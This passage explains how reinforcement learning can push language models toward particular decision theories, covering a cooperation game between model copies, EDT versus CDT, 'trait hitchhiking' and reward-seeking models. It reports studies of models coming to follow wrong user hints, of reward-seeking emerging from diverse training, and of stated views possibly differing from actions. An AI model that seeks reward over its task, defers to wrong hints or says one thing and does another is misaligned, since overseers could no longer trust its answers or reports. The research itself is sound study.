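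In the helping game, for example, suppose an agent and its copy have both come to help 95% of the time, and choose independently. Helping earns the agent 0.9 on average and defecting earns it 1.9. As long as the agent occasionally defects, it will notice the difference and defect more often. Its copy changes in the same way. When both help only 5% of the time, helping earns −0.9 and defecting earns 0.1, so defecting is still better by 1. Defection is the only ratifiable choice and the only one the agent can settle on.

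Bell and colleagues also showed that a learning agent may never settle on a stable policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some problems the agent normally fails to converge to it.

Caspar Oesterheld has argued that doing what has worked in the past leads to evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent who has played many rounds of Newcomb's problem will find that taking one box usually came with more money, so if she repeats whatever has gone best, she will take one box, as EDT recommends.

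The two arguments seem to conflict, but they describe different records of past success. Suppose an agent and its copy have played the helping game many times. In half the games, both tended to help, with a probability of 90%. In the other half, both helped with a probability of 10%. The average payoffs are:

| | Helping | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which both usually helped | 0.80 | 1.80 |
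| Games in which both usually defected | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| All games together | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Defecting is better by 1 in each half of the record, but helping is better in the record as a whole because most of the helping happened when the copy was helping too. An agent that looks only at the overall averages would help, as Oesterheld's argument suggests, while an agent that compares actions taken while its tendencies were fixed would defect. Kimi's training compared outputs in the second way, because all the outputs in a group came from the same version of the model.

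The agent who relies on overall averages may not keep helping. Once she and her copy nearly always help, each occasional defection earns close to 2, which gradually raises the average for defection above the average for helping. Helping would last only if her exploratory choices matched her copy's, as they could if both used the same random numbers. Defecting would then always earn 0 and helping would always earn 1.

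Commenters on the Kimi experiment proposed a method that might more reliably favour helping. A developer makes several slightly altered versions of a model, lets each version play against copies of itself, and moves the model towards the versions that score best. In the helping game, a version's average score equals its probability of helping, so the method should favour versions that help more. The method selects among sets of weights, as evolution selects among genes, whereas Kimi's training compared choices made with the same weights.

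*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which simple learning agents faced Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned the action with the highest expected utility, and the researchers concluded that an agent's decisions depend most on what is rewarded and how. Later researchers have looked for agents that evaluate whole policies instead of learning a value for each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes one such agent for simple Newcomb-like problems.

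The person or program that assigns the reward may also have a decision theory, which then affects the agent's behaviour alongside the agent's own. Oesterheld (2019) considered an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer who judges the expected value of its actions. Suppose an overseer in the helping game sees only the agent's choice and must estimate how good the outcome will be. An overseer who follows EDT and expects the copies to match gives 1 for helping and 0 for defecting. An agent that tries to get a high score will help, even if it follows CDT, because helping causes the overseer to give the higher score.

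### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Kimi endorsed causal decision theory more often as it defected more often, even though the scoring depended only on whether an output cooperated or defected. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this process trait hitchhiking and give an equation for it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, such as arguing for CDT. Let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If s depends only on the prompt and the output, the average level of the trait changes by

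ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. This equation is a form of George Price's, which Hamilton used to revise his measure of relatedness. It needs a second term for traits inside the model, such as patterns of activity, because training can change how strong these are when the model produces the same output.

For example, suppose that half of a model's outputs defect, and that 80% of the defecting outputs and 10% of the cooperating outputs argue for CDT, which is 45% of all outputs. If a training step raises the share of defecting outputs to 60%, then ω is 1.2 for defecting outputs and 0.8 for cooperating outputs. The share that argue for CDT rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, although the reward did not depend on the arguments. Harmful basking spread in the same way in the earlier insect example.

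Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. The share of hints that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time eventually followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change throughout training.

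The equation is true by definition, so the match confirms only that the researchers could estimate its terms accurately. To calculate ω, they needed the model's probabilities before and after each step. Like the general version of Hamilton's rule, the equation therefore describes a change without predicting it. It would not explain why training Kimi on market stalls and fishing boats changed its answers to abstract questions. That depends on how a change in the model's weights affects its responses to prompts it did not train on.

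Teun van der Weij and colleagues address a similar question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), using Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They hope these measurements will let researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative, and remove the pressures that produce harmful traits.

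A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a reward and acts accordingly. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reward-seeking is useful in many environments. A reward-seeking model would have defected in Kimi's training, where each output was scored with the other outputs held fixed. The researcher Alex Mallen has argued that reward-seeking models trained in such settings are likely to follow causal decision theory more broadly. If both players shared a reward, though, the same motive would lead a model to cooperate.

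Current models show no obvious drift towards CDT. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite decision theory, both named FDT in all 100 samples, and stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT than weaker ones. One of the benchmark's developers took this as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much training of the relevant kind. Alternatively, models may act differently from their stated views. Researchers could check this by giving them real decisions whose outcomes depend on what their copies do.
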